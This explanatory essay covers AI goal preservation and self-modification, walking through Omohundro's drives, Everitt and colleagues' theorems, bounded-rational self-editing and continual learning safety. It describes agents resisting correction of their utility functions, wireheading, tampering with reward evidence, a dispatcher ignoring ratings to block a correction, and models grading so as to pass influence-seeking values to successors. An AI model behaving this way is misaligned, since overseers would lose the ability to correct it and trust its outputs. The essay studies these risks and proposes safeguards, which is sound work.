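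Restoring the written goal may not undo such a shift. In a small preliminary experiment, *Layered Mutability* (2026) replaced an agent's description of itself as careful with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent accumulate memories under the new description. The agent still answered in the decisive style after the original description was restored, because its memories had preserved that tendency.

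Goertzel proposes the opposite test: deleting the statement of a goal to see whether the agent's memories and habits rebuild it and let it control behaviour again. He says an agent *possesses* a goal only if this happens, and otherwise merely stores it. He had not yet run the experiments. If the goal did return, that would be reassuring if it was the intended one, but it would also mean a bad goal could survive an attempt to delete it.

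With the agent that gives refunds, a designer would learn more by taking away its power to issue refunds and seeing how it handles the next unreasonable complaint. If it offers discounts or free gifts to get a high rating, ratings have probably become its effective goal. If it goes back to judging complaints on their merits, it had only learned a bad rule about refunds.

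## What the goal-preservation theorems show

The goal-preservation theorems give conditions under which an agent will leave its own goal alone. The agent they concern can foresee that an edit would change what its later self pursues, and it chooses whether to make the edit. They therefore don't cover the agent that learned to grant refunds for high ratings, which never considered whether to adopt a new goal.

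### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known form. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a drive, by which he means a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

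1. The agent chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. These actions include changes to its own software and hardware, and the agent can predict at least roughly what such changes would do.
3. A change to itself can affect everything it does afterwards.
4. A later self with a different goal would serve the present goal worse than a later self with the same goal.
5. The agent will therefore avoid changing its goal.

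For example, an agent that loves books would do badly by its own standard if someone persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes three exceptions to the fourth premise. An agent's utility function might reward it for storing a different utility function. The agent might need the memory that part of its utility function takes up, and expect never to use that part. Or it might add a desire to take revenge even when doing so harms itself, and reveal this to a rival, who would then believe its threats. In all three cases, the stored utility function affects the outcome directly, not only through the agent's later choices.

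### Three ways to judge the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns the argument into a mathematical model. Each of the agent's actions combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every possible history of actions and observations. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies utility that is *k* steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. Its expected total is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

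Everitt and colleagues assume that neither the agent's utility nor its predictions about the world depend on which edits it has made. This assumption rules out all three of Omohundro's exceptions.

In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a program, which replies with the state of the game and a reward. The agent's utility is that reward. Because of a bug, the agent can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

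- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function that it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function, but predicts that its current policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it installs.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts that the policy it installs will choose its later actions.

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the agent earns an average of 0.6 per step while it tries to win. After the edit, it would play carelessly and earn 0.1 per step. It can still make a good move on the step when it types the command, so the edit is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5 by the original standard.

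| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps its goal |

Theorem 14 in the paper generalizes the first row. For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to install a utility function that returns 1, because the agent then expects 1 at every step, and no policy can yield more. Afterwards, the agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone shuts it down.

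Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that make the same moves and differ only in one self-modification. It may therefore damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer. An agent may know that it can modify itself, and even have an accurate model of its own hardware, and still evaluate its plans in this way.

### Why a realistic agent keeps its goal

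According to Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof goes step by step:

1. The first policy acts optimally, by assumption.
2. Suppose the policy in use at some later step also acts optimally, and that it is considering a successor that would do worse than the first policy after some observation.
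3. The agent gives every observation some probability, so it expects less from installing this successor than from reinstalling the first policy.
4. An optimal policy therefore won't install it. Whatever it does install will act optimally at the next step, and the argument repeats.

The third step is the comparison between 1.5 and 6 in the chess example. It relies on the assumption about edits, because without it an earlier edit might have changed what the first policy could still achieve.

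The agent may still make harmless edits, such as replacing its code with an equivalent program. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, so Hibbard's result offers little protection. Their theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

However, the result covers only the histories that the agent reaches. An installed policy might contain terrible instructions for situations that could arise only from actions the agent never takes. Those instructions do no harm unless a fault or someone else causes one of those actions. The result also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions are edits and what they would do. Everitt and colleagues leave agents that have to learn this to later work.

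The theorem doesn't prevent the agent from tampering with its evidence either. The chess player could keep its utility function and alter the chess program to always report a win. Omohundro addresses a similar problem by defining utility by what happens in the world instead of by a number in a register. That removes the incentive to inflate the number, but the agent then needs a reliable way to find out what has happened.

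### What the agent may refuse or remove

An agent that protects its goal will do so even if the goal is mistaken. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function.

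The theorems also imply a problem for agents that learn what to value. If the designer lets the utility function itself change as the agent learns, the agent will judge future changes by its current utility function and prefer to stop learning. A fixed instruction to do whatever people turn out to want would avoid this particular conflict, because learning would then serve the current goal.

The other warning is that a realistic agent may remove its own random exploration, because exploring at random usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimates. Designers often add such exploration because an agent with a wrong model of the world may need to try actions that look bad by that model. The dispatcher, for example, occasionally compares whole routes even when it expects to waste half an hour. If it could edit that habit, it might delete its only way of learning about the faster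 computer.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses the problem of correction by converting a goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates. In its main theorem, an action can come in two versions, one in which the agent accepts an update and one in which it doesn't. Under a stated condition, an optimal policy for the converted goal takes the accepting version wherever the original policy would have taken either, and otherwise behaves as before. The agent can then accept correction without performing worse at its task. Like Theorem 16, though, this result describes optimal policies, so a designer can't assume that it holds for an agent that only approximates one.

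### Does rationality require the current goal?

Everitt and colleagues define a realistic agent as one that judges the future by its current utility function, but they don't show that a rational agent has to do so. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, published in 2025, argues that it doesn't have to. On this view, an agent that abandons a goal will later fail to pursue it, but by then the goal is no longer its own. The agent therefore never neglects a means to a goal that it has at the time.

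Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. She doesn't press it. In a forum discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic used this case to argue that Marian is irrational on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall then and can't get one without keeping the goal.

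The critic's reply seems right if wanting a blue wall includes caring on Monday about how the wall looks on Tuesday. The paper's defender in the discussion uses a looser notion of a goal, under which a later failure doesn't matter if the agent has stopped caring by then. The defender accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claims only that instrumental rationality permits AI systems to abandon their goals, not that they will.

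In practice, a designer needs to know which kind of agent training has produced. Another participant expected AI systems to protect their goals because people do, and because some current systems seem to. The defender found this plausible, but noted that it concerns systems that resemble us, whereas Omohundro's argument was meant to cover any capable agent. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to support a weaker general claim, that rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires even if they are chosen at random. Some agents could still choose to change their desires despite this bias.

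### When optimization is slightly imperfect

Theorem 16 requires a perfect first policy, which no real agent has. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens without one. They consider four imperfections:

- The agent optimizes imperfectly, so that its total expected utility is up to ε below the best possible.
- Its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step.
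- Its beliefs are wrong, so that the probability it gives to any event at the next step is off by up to ε.
- It discounts the future more heavily than it should.

Only the first can make the agent's performance deteriorate over time. At step *t*, the expected loss from then on, compared with going back to the first policy, is at most

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

A loss of δ at step *t* is only γᵗ⁻¹δ when discounted to the start. The agent's total discounted loss is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The second term caps the loss because the agent can't lose more than the maximum utility.

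With ε at 0.01, the bound grows as follows:

| Steps since the start | Largest loss when γ = 0.9 | Largest loss when γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 0.017 |
| 66 | 10 (the ceiling) | 0.019 |
| 500 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 917 | 10 | 100 (the ceiling) |

Tětek and colleagues show that the loss can come close to this bound. In their construction, each policy installs the next one in a series. With γ at 0.9, the policies act perfectly for 66 steps, and all the later ones get no utility. The original agent accepts the whole series because losing all utility from step 67 onwards reduces its discounted utility by only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or 0.0096. An agent that cares only about discounted utility loses almost nothing, but a designer may have included the discount factor just to make planning manageable and still want the agent to work well in a year's time.

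The bound is also an average over what the agent might observe, so the loss can be far larger in an unlucky case. In an example adapted from the paper, an edit makes the agent useless after an observation that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. If it does come first, the agent loses 9 units of utility with γ at 0.9. The edit lowers expected utility by only 0.009, so an agent with an ε of 0.01 may accept it.

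### Why errors of knowledge don't compound

An agent with a slightly wrong utility function can still optimize it perfectly. Theorem 16 then applies to the wrong function, so every later policy will be optimal under that function. The agent's mistake persists but doesn't grow. The same reasoning applies to wrong beliefs and a wrong discount factor.

If the agent's estimate of every policy's value is within ε of the truth, it loses at most 2ε by choosing a worse policy over the best one, because it may rate the best policy ε too low and the worse one ε too high. When the utility function is wrong by 0.01 at each step, the estimates can be wrong by 0.01/(1 − γ). At any step, the agent can therefore lose at most 0.2 when γ is 0.9 and 2 when γ is 0.99.

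Errors of knowledge can cause large losses even when self-modification doesn't make them worse, so a designer can't ignore them. In another example from Tětek and colleagues, one action is safe and the other has a small chance of ending all future utility. Suppose that chance is 2% per step, but the agent believes that both actions carry a 1% risk. It may then always take the dangerous one. Its beliefs are never off by more than one percentage point, yet with γ at 0.99 it loses about two thirds of the utility it could have had.

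Tětek and colleagues recover Theorem 16 with a shorter proof by setting ε to zero. They add that the original theorem should hold only with probability 1, not in every case. This correction seems to make no difference under the two papers' definitions, which allow finitely many observations at each step and give each a positive probability. Every history that the agent can reach in a finite time therefore has a positive probability, and so would any exception to the theorem.

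### How far the result reaches

Tětek and colleagues prove what could happen in the worst case, and say that not every such agent will do this badly. The worst case requires harm that arrives late. Suppose an edit lowers utility by 0.001 at every step. With γ at 0.9, the total discounted loss is 0.01, whether measured from the start or from any later step. An agent that makes small, evenly spread mistakes therefore needn't deteriorate. The theorem doesn't address how often real edits postpone their harm, which is an empirical question.

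The model also lets the agent install any policy at any step. Real agents can usually change only parts of themselves, which should slow the process down. Tětek and colleagues doubt that this limit offers lasting protection, because an agent in a complex environment might achieve almost any change through many limited ones. They suspect that other models of imperfect reasoning would give similar results over long periods, but haven't proved it. They also leave open whether knowing how unreliable its reasoning is would make an agent more reluctant to edit itself.

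The result depends heavily on the remaining assumption, that nobody corrects the agent. The agent's first policy is still good, and if it is within ε of optimal in every situation, restoring it at any time brings the loss from then on back to at most ε. In the example with γ at 0.9, a designer who restored a saved copy every 20 steps could keep the expected loss below 0.1 instead of letting it reach 10. Tětek and colleagues don't propose this remedy, and it can't undo damage the agent has already done in the world.

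Further training is a less dependable way to correct an agent. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) builds on Wang and colleagues' result that useful edits can destroy an agent's ability to learn. It argues that an agent may keep performing well in the short term while changing what it can represent, how it updates or which edits it accepts. Feedback then has less effect on the agent, even if it never resists. Restoring a saved copy avoids this problem, as long as the agent can't edit the copy.

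### Agents that choose their thoughts approximately

Neither Everitt and colleagues nor Tětek and colleagues model the time and computing power that thinking takes, so we can only infer what their theorems imply for an agent that selects its computations. In their models, a policy produces its action instantly, so a faster program brings no benefit and a perfect agent has no positive reason to edit itself. An agent with limited computing power always has such a reason, because faster code leaves it more time to think or act.

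An agent that estimates the value of its computations is also an imperfect optimizer. In the worked example with the safe and risky options, the myopic rule loses about 0.009 per decision. This loss doesn't grow while the rule only chooses simulations, because the agent starts the next decision with the same rule. But the loss could compound when the agent uses such a rule to decide how carefully to examine a lasting edit to itself.

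Under the myopic rule, a bad estimate of a computation's value can compound, because the rule values each simulation as if it were the last and then may run another. If the agent instead perfectly optimized one consistent, slightly wrong model, the bad estimate would be only an error of knowledge and couldn't compound.

An agent that calculates the value of computation exactly can still accept a harmful edit. Suppose the dispatcher uses a discount factor of 0.9 per morning and considers an edit that might ruin every delivery after 66 mornings. Finding out is worth at most 0.0096 to the dispatcher, so if checking means a loss of 0.01, it should skip the check by its own standard. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same failure would be a loss of about 51, and the check would almost certainly be worthwhile. A designer who cares about the long run should therefore not let the dispatcher use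 the discount factor for today's route to decide how thoroughly to check a permanent edit.

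## Deciding whether a change counts as self-modification

A designer who wants stricter checks for permanent edits has to decide which changes need them. Rewriting the code that chooses simulations clearly needs them. But a driving time the dispatcher stores on Monday can also change which road the van takes a week later, and the dispatcher stores hundreds of such figures a year.

Five criteria for deciding whether a change counts as self-modification give different results even in simple cases. The table shows the results for a calculator that stores a number, Q-learning (a standard method in which an agent adjusts its estimate of an action's value after each reward) and two edits the dispatcher might make.

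| Self-modification is | Calculator stores a number | Q-learning adjusts an estimate | Dispatcher rewrites its search code | Dispatcher shortens its test for edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A switch to a different policy | No | No | Depends on the description | Depends on the description |
| A deliberate edit to low-level algorithms | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any change of internal state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
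| A change to a part declared fixed | No | No, unless the estimates are such a part | If the search code is such a part | If the test is such a part |
| A change to the standard for later changes | No | No | No | Yes |

### One policy for every history

In the model from Everitt and colleagues, a policy specifies an action for every possible history, and an agent modifies itself when it switches to another policy. They point out that a Q-learning agent never does this. Its action in a given situation changes as it learns, but a single policy determines each action from the whole history so far.

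The dispatcher's stored values work in the same way. In the earlier example, each trip on the river road scores only 2, so the road's stored value falls from 8 to 5.9 after four trips. A dispatcher that takes the route with the higher value will then switch to the bridge, which has a stored value of 6. It changes its route while still using the same formula to turn its record of trips into a choice.

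Everitt and colleagues treat the Gödel machine differently, because new source code makes it follow a different policy. But the same redescription works for the Gödel machine. If the dispatcher rewrites its code after four bad trips so that it always takes the bridge, one rule still describes its behaviour before and after the rewrite: it takes the river road until four trips have gone badly, then takes the bridge.

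This redescription works for almost any program. If the original code and the history (including any random numbers the program uses) together determine every rewrite, they also determine which code is running at any moment and what it will do. The whole series of programs is then one function from histories to actions, and the agent never counts as having modified itself. The redescription fails only when something outside the history changes the program, such as an engineer who edits it without the agent receiving any sign of the change. The criterion would therefore count the engineer's edit as a modification but none of the agent's own.

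Everitt and colleagues avoid this result by making the choice of the next policy an explicit part of every action. But someone else could model each Q-learning update as an action that installs a new policy, and under that model Q-learning would modify itself at every step. An explicit list of possible modifications helps in proving theorems, but the modeller decides what goes on it.

### Deliberate edits to low-level algorithms

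In the 2013 forum discussion of tiling agents, one participant defined self-modification more narrowly, to include directly editing one's own low-level algorithms through high-level deliberation but not changing one's diet to think differently. The participant cared little about the word and offered "fzoom" as a substitute.

Another participant asked what "low-level" meant and described a forecaster who works with a computer to predict the weather. If the two count as one system, the system edits itself whenever the forecaster improves the computer's program, but it isn't obvious whether that edit is low-level. The same participant's earlier example of learned mental habits, such as explicitly using probability to update beliefs, raises a similar doubt. This habit is low-level if the term means whatever shapes most later reasoning, but if it means neurons, no habit qualifies, however much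 it changes.

The narrow definition fits the Löbian obstacle, which concerns an agent that reasons about an exact specification of itself. It fits agents built on language models less well. These agents can deliberately edit their prompts, but doing so doesn't change the trained model. Training does change the model's basic machinery, but usually without any deliberation by the model. The definition would therefore exclude both the saved strategies that made Shao and colleagues' coding agent less likely to refuse harmful requests and the training that made other models less safe.

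### Taking in any information

A participant in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* took the opposite view, that any agent taking in information about the world is always implicitly modifying itself. Someone replied that a calculator would then modify itself too, though not in any way that matters, and another participant asked why that wouldn't matter.

One proposal for deciding what counts as self-modification used the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A fixed table specifies what the machine does for each combination of internal state and symbol. Running the machine changes its state and the tape but never the table. On this account, entering 0.7734 into a calculator or moving the blocks in Tetris isn't self-modification, because the rules stay the same. A universal Turing machine does modify itself, since it reads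 its table from the tape and can run any program written there.

Another participant objected that a universal machine also has a fixed table, and that it treats the table on its tape as just data. It could imitate a machine whose table changes during the run, and the imitated machine would seem to modify itself in a deeper sense. But the imitated machine could in turn be a universal machine with a fixed table, imitating another machine. Whether a change counts as self-modification therefore depends on which layer one describes. Agents built on language models have similar layers. A fixed program loads the model's parameters, the parameters process a prompt, and the prompt may contain instructions about how to treat later instructions.

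Another participant responded to the broad view with a more practical test, under which an AI is self-modifying only if it can effectively make any change to its source code at any time. This participant also distinguished making arbitrary calculations from running arbitrary code. The dispatcher could work out, without affecting the real van, what a version of itself that ignored punctuality would do. But if it runs that version as a program with permission to write to the dispatcher's own files, the program can change everything else the dispatcher does. A designer can check those permissions without deciding which layer is the real agent.

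### Parts that the designer declares fixed

The participant who separated calculating from running code also imagined an agent with three parts: a thinking algorithm, a decision algorithm that contains the goal, and a database of beliefs. Only the database can change. For such an agent, self-modification could mean any change to a part that the designer has declared fixed. The designer can easily check for this by comparing the part with a saved copy.

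However, a fixed part can depend on a changeable one. The participant acknowledged that a goal makes sense only in the context of certain beliefs. Suppose the dispatcher's goal is to deliver punctually to "active customers", and its database determines who is active. If the database drops everyone who hasn't ordered for a week, the goal's code still matches the saved copy, but the van serves fewer people.

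Researchers also disagree about which parts belong on the fixed list. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) keeps the language model and the evaluator fixed in its analysis, while the agent's skills, archive, feedback memory and *harness* (the program around the model) can change in every round. If the fixed list contains only the model and the evaluator, this agent never modifies itself, however much its harness changes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) notes that continual learning in neural networks traditionally meant adapting the parameters. Its definition for agents built on language models also covers lasting changes to the harness, even if the parameters stay the same.

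### Changes to the standard

The last criterion is whether a change alters the standard the agent uses to judge later changes. The participant who asked about mental habits suggested something close to this. To them, Löb's theorem seemed relevant only when an agent tries to show that one set of fundamental standards for belief is better than another, not when it builds better arms, faster computers or more efficient search algorithms.

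To apply this criterion, a designer has to separate changes in the standard from changes in the evidence. New traffic data may lead the dispatcher to reject an edit it would have accepted yesterday, even though its standard is the same. The designer can therefore give the dispatcher's versions from before and after a change the same proposals and evidence. If their verdicts differ, the standard has changed.

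Suppose a proposed edit gains 6 points over the first five simulated mornings but loses 10 over all hundred. A dispatcher that tests edits on all hundred mornings will reject it, but will accept it after cutting the test to the first five. If the dispatcher has only stored new driving times, it will give the same verdict as its earlier version, provided both have those times. Comparing the two versions' verdicts on a sample of proposals can also detect a standard that has changed through a note or a compiled rule, though it may miss a change that affects only proposals outside the sample.

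This criterion excludes some changes that most people would call self-modification. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote their own code for 80 rounds but couldn't alter the tests that scored them, so by this criterion they never modified themselves.

### Where the agent ends

Any criterion for self-modification is hard to apply without a boundary between the agent and its environment. Tětek and colleagues assume this boundary, as Everitt and colleagues do, by giving the agent special actions that modify it. They warn that it may not be possible to define self-modification for an agent embedded in its environment, because no clear boundary separates the two. They also list indirect ways for an agent to change itself, such as manipulating the person who controls it, exploiting its own bugs or influencing the development of a future AI.

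Suppose the dispatcher can't edit its own settings, but every evening it sends the manager a list of recommended ones, and the manager enters them without reading them. It's debatable whether the dispatcher or the manager changed the settings, but either way the new settings determine the next day's routes. A designer can avoid this question by tracking everything the agent's later decisions depend on, including shared files and the habits of the people around it.

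### What depends on the answer

If learning counts as self-modification, the arguments for goal preservation apply to learning too. An agent that can foresee how learning will change its goals has a reason to prevent it, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it may turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. But learning usually brings skill, so the agent may do better to steer its learning than to stop it.

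For example, suppose another month of feedback would teach the dispatcher shortcuts worth 1 point a morning, but would also teach it to favour customers who give high ratings, which would lose 3 points a morning by its present utility function.

| Choice | Effect on each morning's score, by the present utility function |
|---|---|
| Learn from all the feedback | −2 |
| Stop learning | 0 |
| Learn from drivers' reports but ignore ratings | +1 |

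A dispatcher that foresees this will ignore the ratings. If the company introduced the ratings to correct a mistake in the utility function, the dispatcher has blocked the correction without editing any code.

If learning doesn't count as self-modification, the theorems can fail to cover gradual drift. An agent that uses Q-learning follows one policy throughout, so it never modifies itself, whatever it learns. Theorem 16 guarantees good behaviour only because it assumes that this policy was optimal from the start. Tětek and colleagues' bound has a similar gap because they measure an agent's loss by comparing it with an unmodified agent in the same situation. An unmodified learner with the same history would have learned the same things, so the measured loss is zero even if the van arrives later every month.

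This also matters when a designer restores a saved copy to undo drift. If the copy reads the same memory files as the version it replaces, much of the drift may return, so the designer also has to decide how much of the memory to restore.

Language model researchers now face this problem under the name *continual learning*. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* introduces a series of posts from June 2026 by researchers at Aether, a small AI safety organization, and their collaborators. It defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment. These updates can affect the model's parameters, the text it is working with, its memory, its tools or the program around it. By this definition, even a file of saved instructions is an early form of continual learning. A later post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, nevertheless describes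 the capability as still largely missing from language models.

In another post from the series, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Rauno Arike and colleagues describe three ways in which such learning might change an agent's goals:

- The agent learns from everyday work that nobody selected with safety in mind. They compare this with people who are paid by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time.
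- The agent reflects on its values and comes to treat them as special cases of a simpler, broader one, as some people move from ordinary moral intuitions to utilitarianism.
- Values spread from one copy of a model to others through shared memory or shared updates to the parameters.

The goal-preservation theorems fit these cases poorly. An agent that learns from everyday work may never consider its goals at all, and one that reflects on them may not be able to predict what it will conclude.

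How often agents will reflect in this way is uncertain. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* treats it as a real possibility that they will reflect only on strategies, or that good initial training will keep their goals much the same even after reflection. One experiment it proposes is to give a model a list of principles to revise, pass the revised list to a fresh copy, and repeat until a copy makes no further changes. This would show which principles are stable when a model reflects on them, but not whether they survive learning without reflection.

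Whether learning counts as self-modification also determines how long a safety test remains valid. If it does, a test before release covers a different agent from the one people will be using six months later. Arike and colleagues suggest that testers might construct artificial memories of the right size, but doubt that these would reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real use.

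### Five questions for a designer

Because the criteria serve different purposes, a designer can learn more from five separate questions about a change than from a single definition.

1. What persists after the current decision? If nothing does, the agent has only controlled its thinking, and the designer can stop here. An altered file isn't enough to show that behaviour will change. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent has learned continually only if experience has changed its later behaviour, and the gain survives delay and interference. The designer can check by running the agent with and without the stored item some time later.
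2. What does the change govern? The designer should estimate how many later decisions could come out differently, including those of other copies that share the same memory. The more there are, the wider the range of cases to test.
3. Does it touch evaluation? The designer can compare the old and new versions' verdicts on the same proposals and evidence. If the verdicts differ, someone outside the agent should approve the change, because the agent's own test is no longer the one the designer approved.
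4. Did the agent choose it for its effect on later thinking? If so, the goal-preservation arguments are relevant, and the designer should expect the agent to resist some changes and steer others. If not, those arguments offer no protection, and the designer has to look for drift in the agent's behaviour.
5. Can someone undo it, together with everything the agent has since derived from it? If not, the designer needs stronger evidence before allowing it.

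A change that persists and governs later decisions is self-modification in the loose sense, and in a strict sense if it also affects evaluation. The answers to the last two questions don't change this classification, but they help the designer choose safeguards.

| Change | What persists | What it governs | Touches evaluation? | Chosen for its effect on later thinking? | Can someone undo it? | Self-modification? |
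|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra search | Nothing, if the agent discards the result | This decision | No | No, only for this decision | Nothing to undo | No |
| Saved note | Text | Decisions that retrieve it | Yes, if it ranks goals or defines success | Usually | Yes, but conclusions based on it may remain | Loose, sometimes strict |
| Value update | A number | Choices that use the number | No, though a wrong number can mislead a test | No, if it is automatic | Yes, if a log keeps the old number | Loose |
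| Compiled rule | A condition and an action | Every case that meets the condition | Only if it applies when the agent judges changes | Not in Soar, which compiles rules automatically | Yes, if the designer can find it | Loose, rarely strict |
| Edited prompt | Standing instructions | Every later task that uses the prompt | Often, since prompts state goals | Yes, if the agent made the edit | Yes, but memories formed under it may remain | Loose, often strict |
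| Weight update | The model's parameters | Potentially everything | Probably, if the same model judges changes | Seldom by the agent itself | Only by restoring earlier parameters | Loose, often strict |
| Work on training a successor | Another model's parameters | The successor's decisions | Yes, if the model grades answers or writes tests | Possibly | Easily before release, less so afterwards | Depends on where the agent ends |

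A saved note can be trivial or very serious, so a designer should judge it by what it governs, whatever its length. Arike and colleagues describe an agent that is instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, finds that these goals conflict, and ranks one above the others. Until recently, a language model lost such conclusions at the end of a conversation. If the agent can save its ranking, one line of text may settle every similar conflict from then on. Seth Herd points out in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* that even a limited memory is enough for an agent's conclusions about its goals to have long-term effects.

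Weight updates are harder to inspect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that a model's safety training is stored in the same parameters that continual learning changes, so further learning could gradually overwrite it. Restoring the old parameters would undo the damage but also remove everything useful the model had learned since.

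*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* therefore recommends storing as much learning as possible in plain text that people can read and edit. But Arike and colleagues note that an agent can easily copy files containing everything it has learned, and deleting the originals won't remove the copies. For updates to the parameters, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests keeping the version of the model from before deployment, which would take over writing whenever the updated model's word choices had differed from its own by more than a set total. The post offers this as an idea to explore and doesn't report testing it.

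Work on a successor is difficult to classify because the model doing it may not change at all. Under any criterion based only on the model's own code and parameters, it hasn't modified itself. Tětek and colleagues, however, count influencing a future AI as an indirect means of self-modification. The kind of work the model does matters more than whether it's called self-modification. A model that writes faster training code makes its successor cheaper to train, but one that grades a hundred thousand practice answers passes on its own grading standard, along with its mistakes.

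It is also hard to tell whether the model chose its grades for their effect on the successor, since people assigned the task. Arike and colleagues cite an argument by Alex Mallen that long-term, influence-seeking values are especially likely to spread in this way, because they give a model a reason to pass them on, while a preference for short answers does not. The argument does not address how often such values arise. A designer can look for signs that the model is grading to influence its successor by recording its grades and having people regrade a random sample before anyone trains the successor on them.
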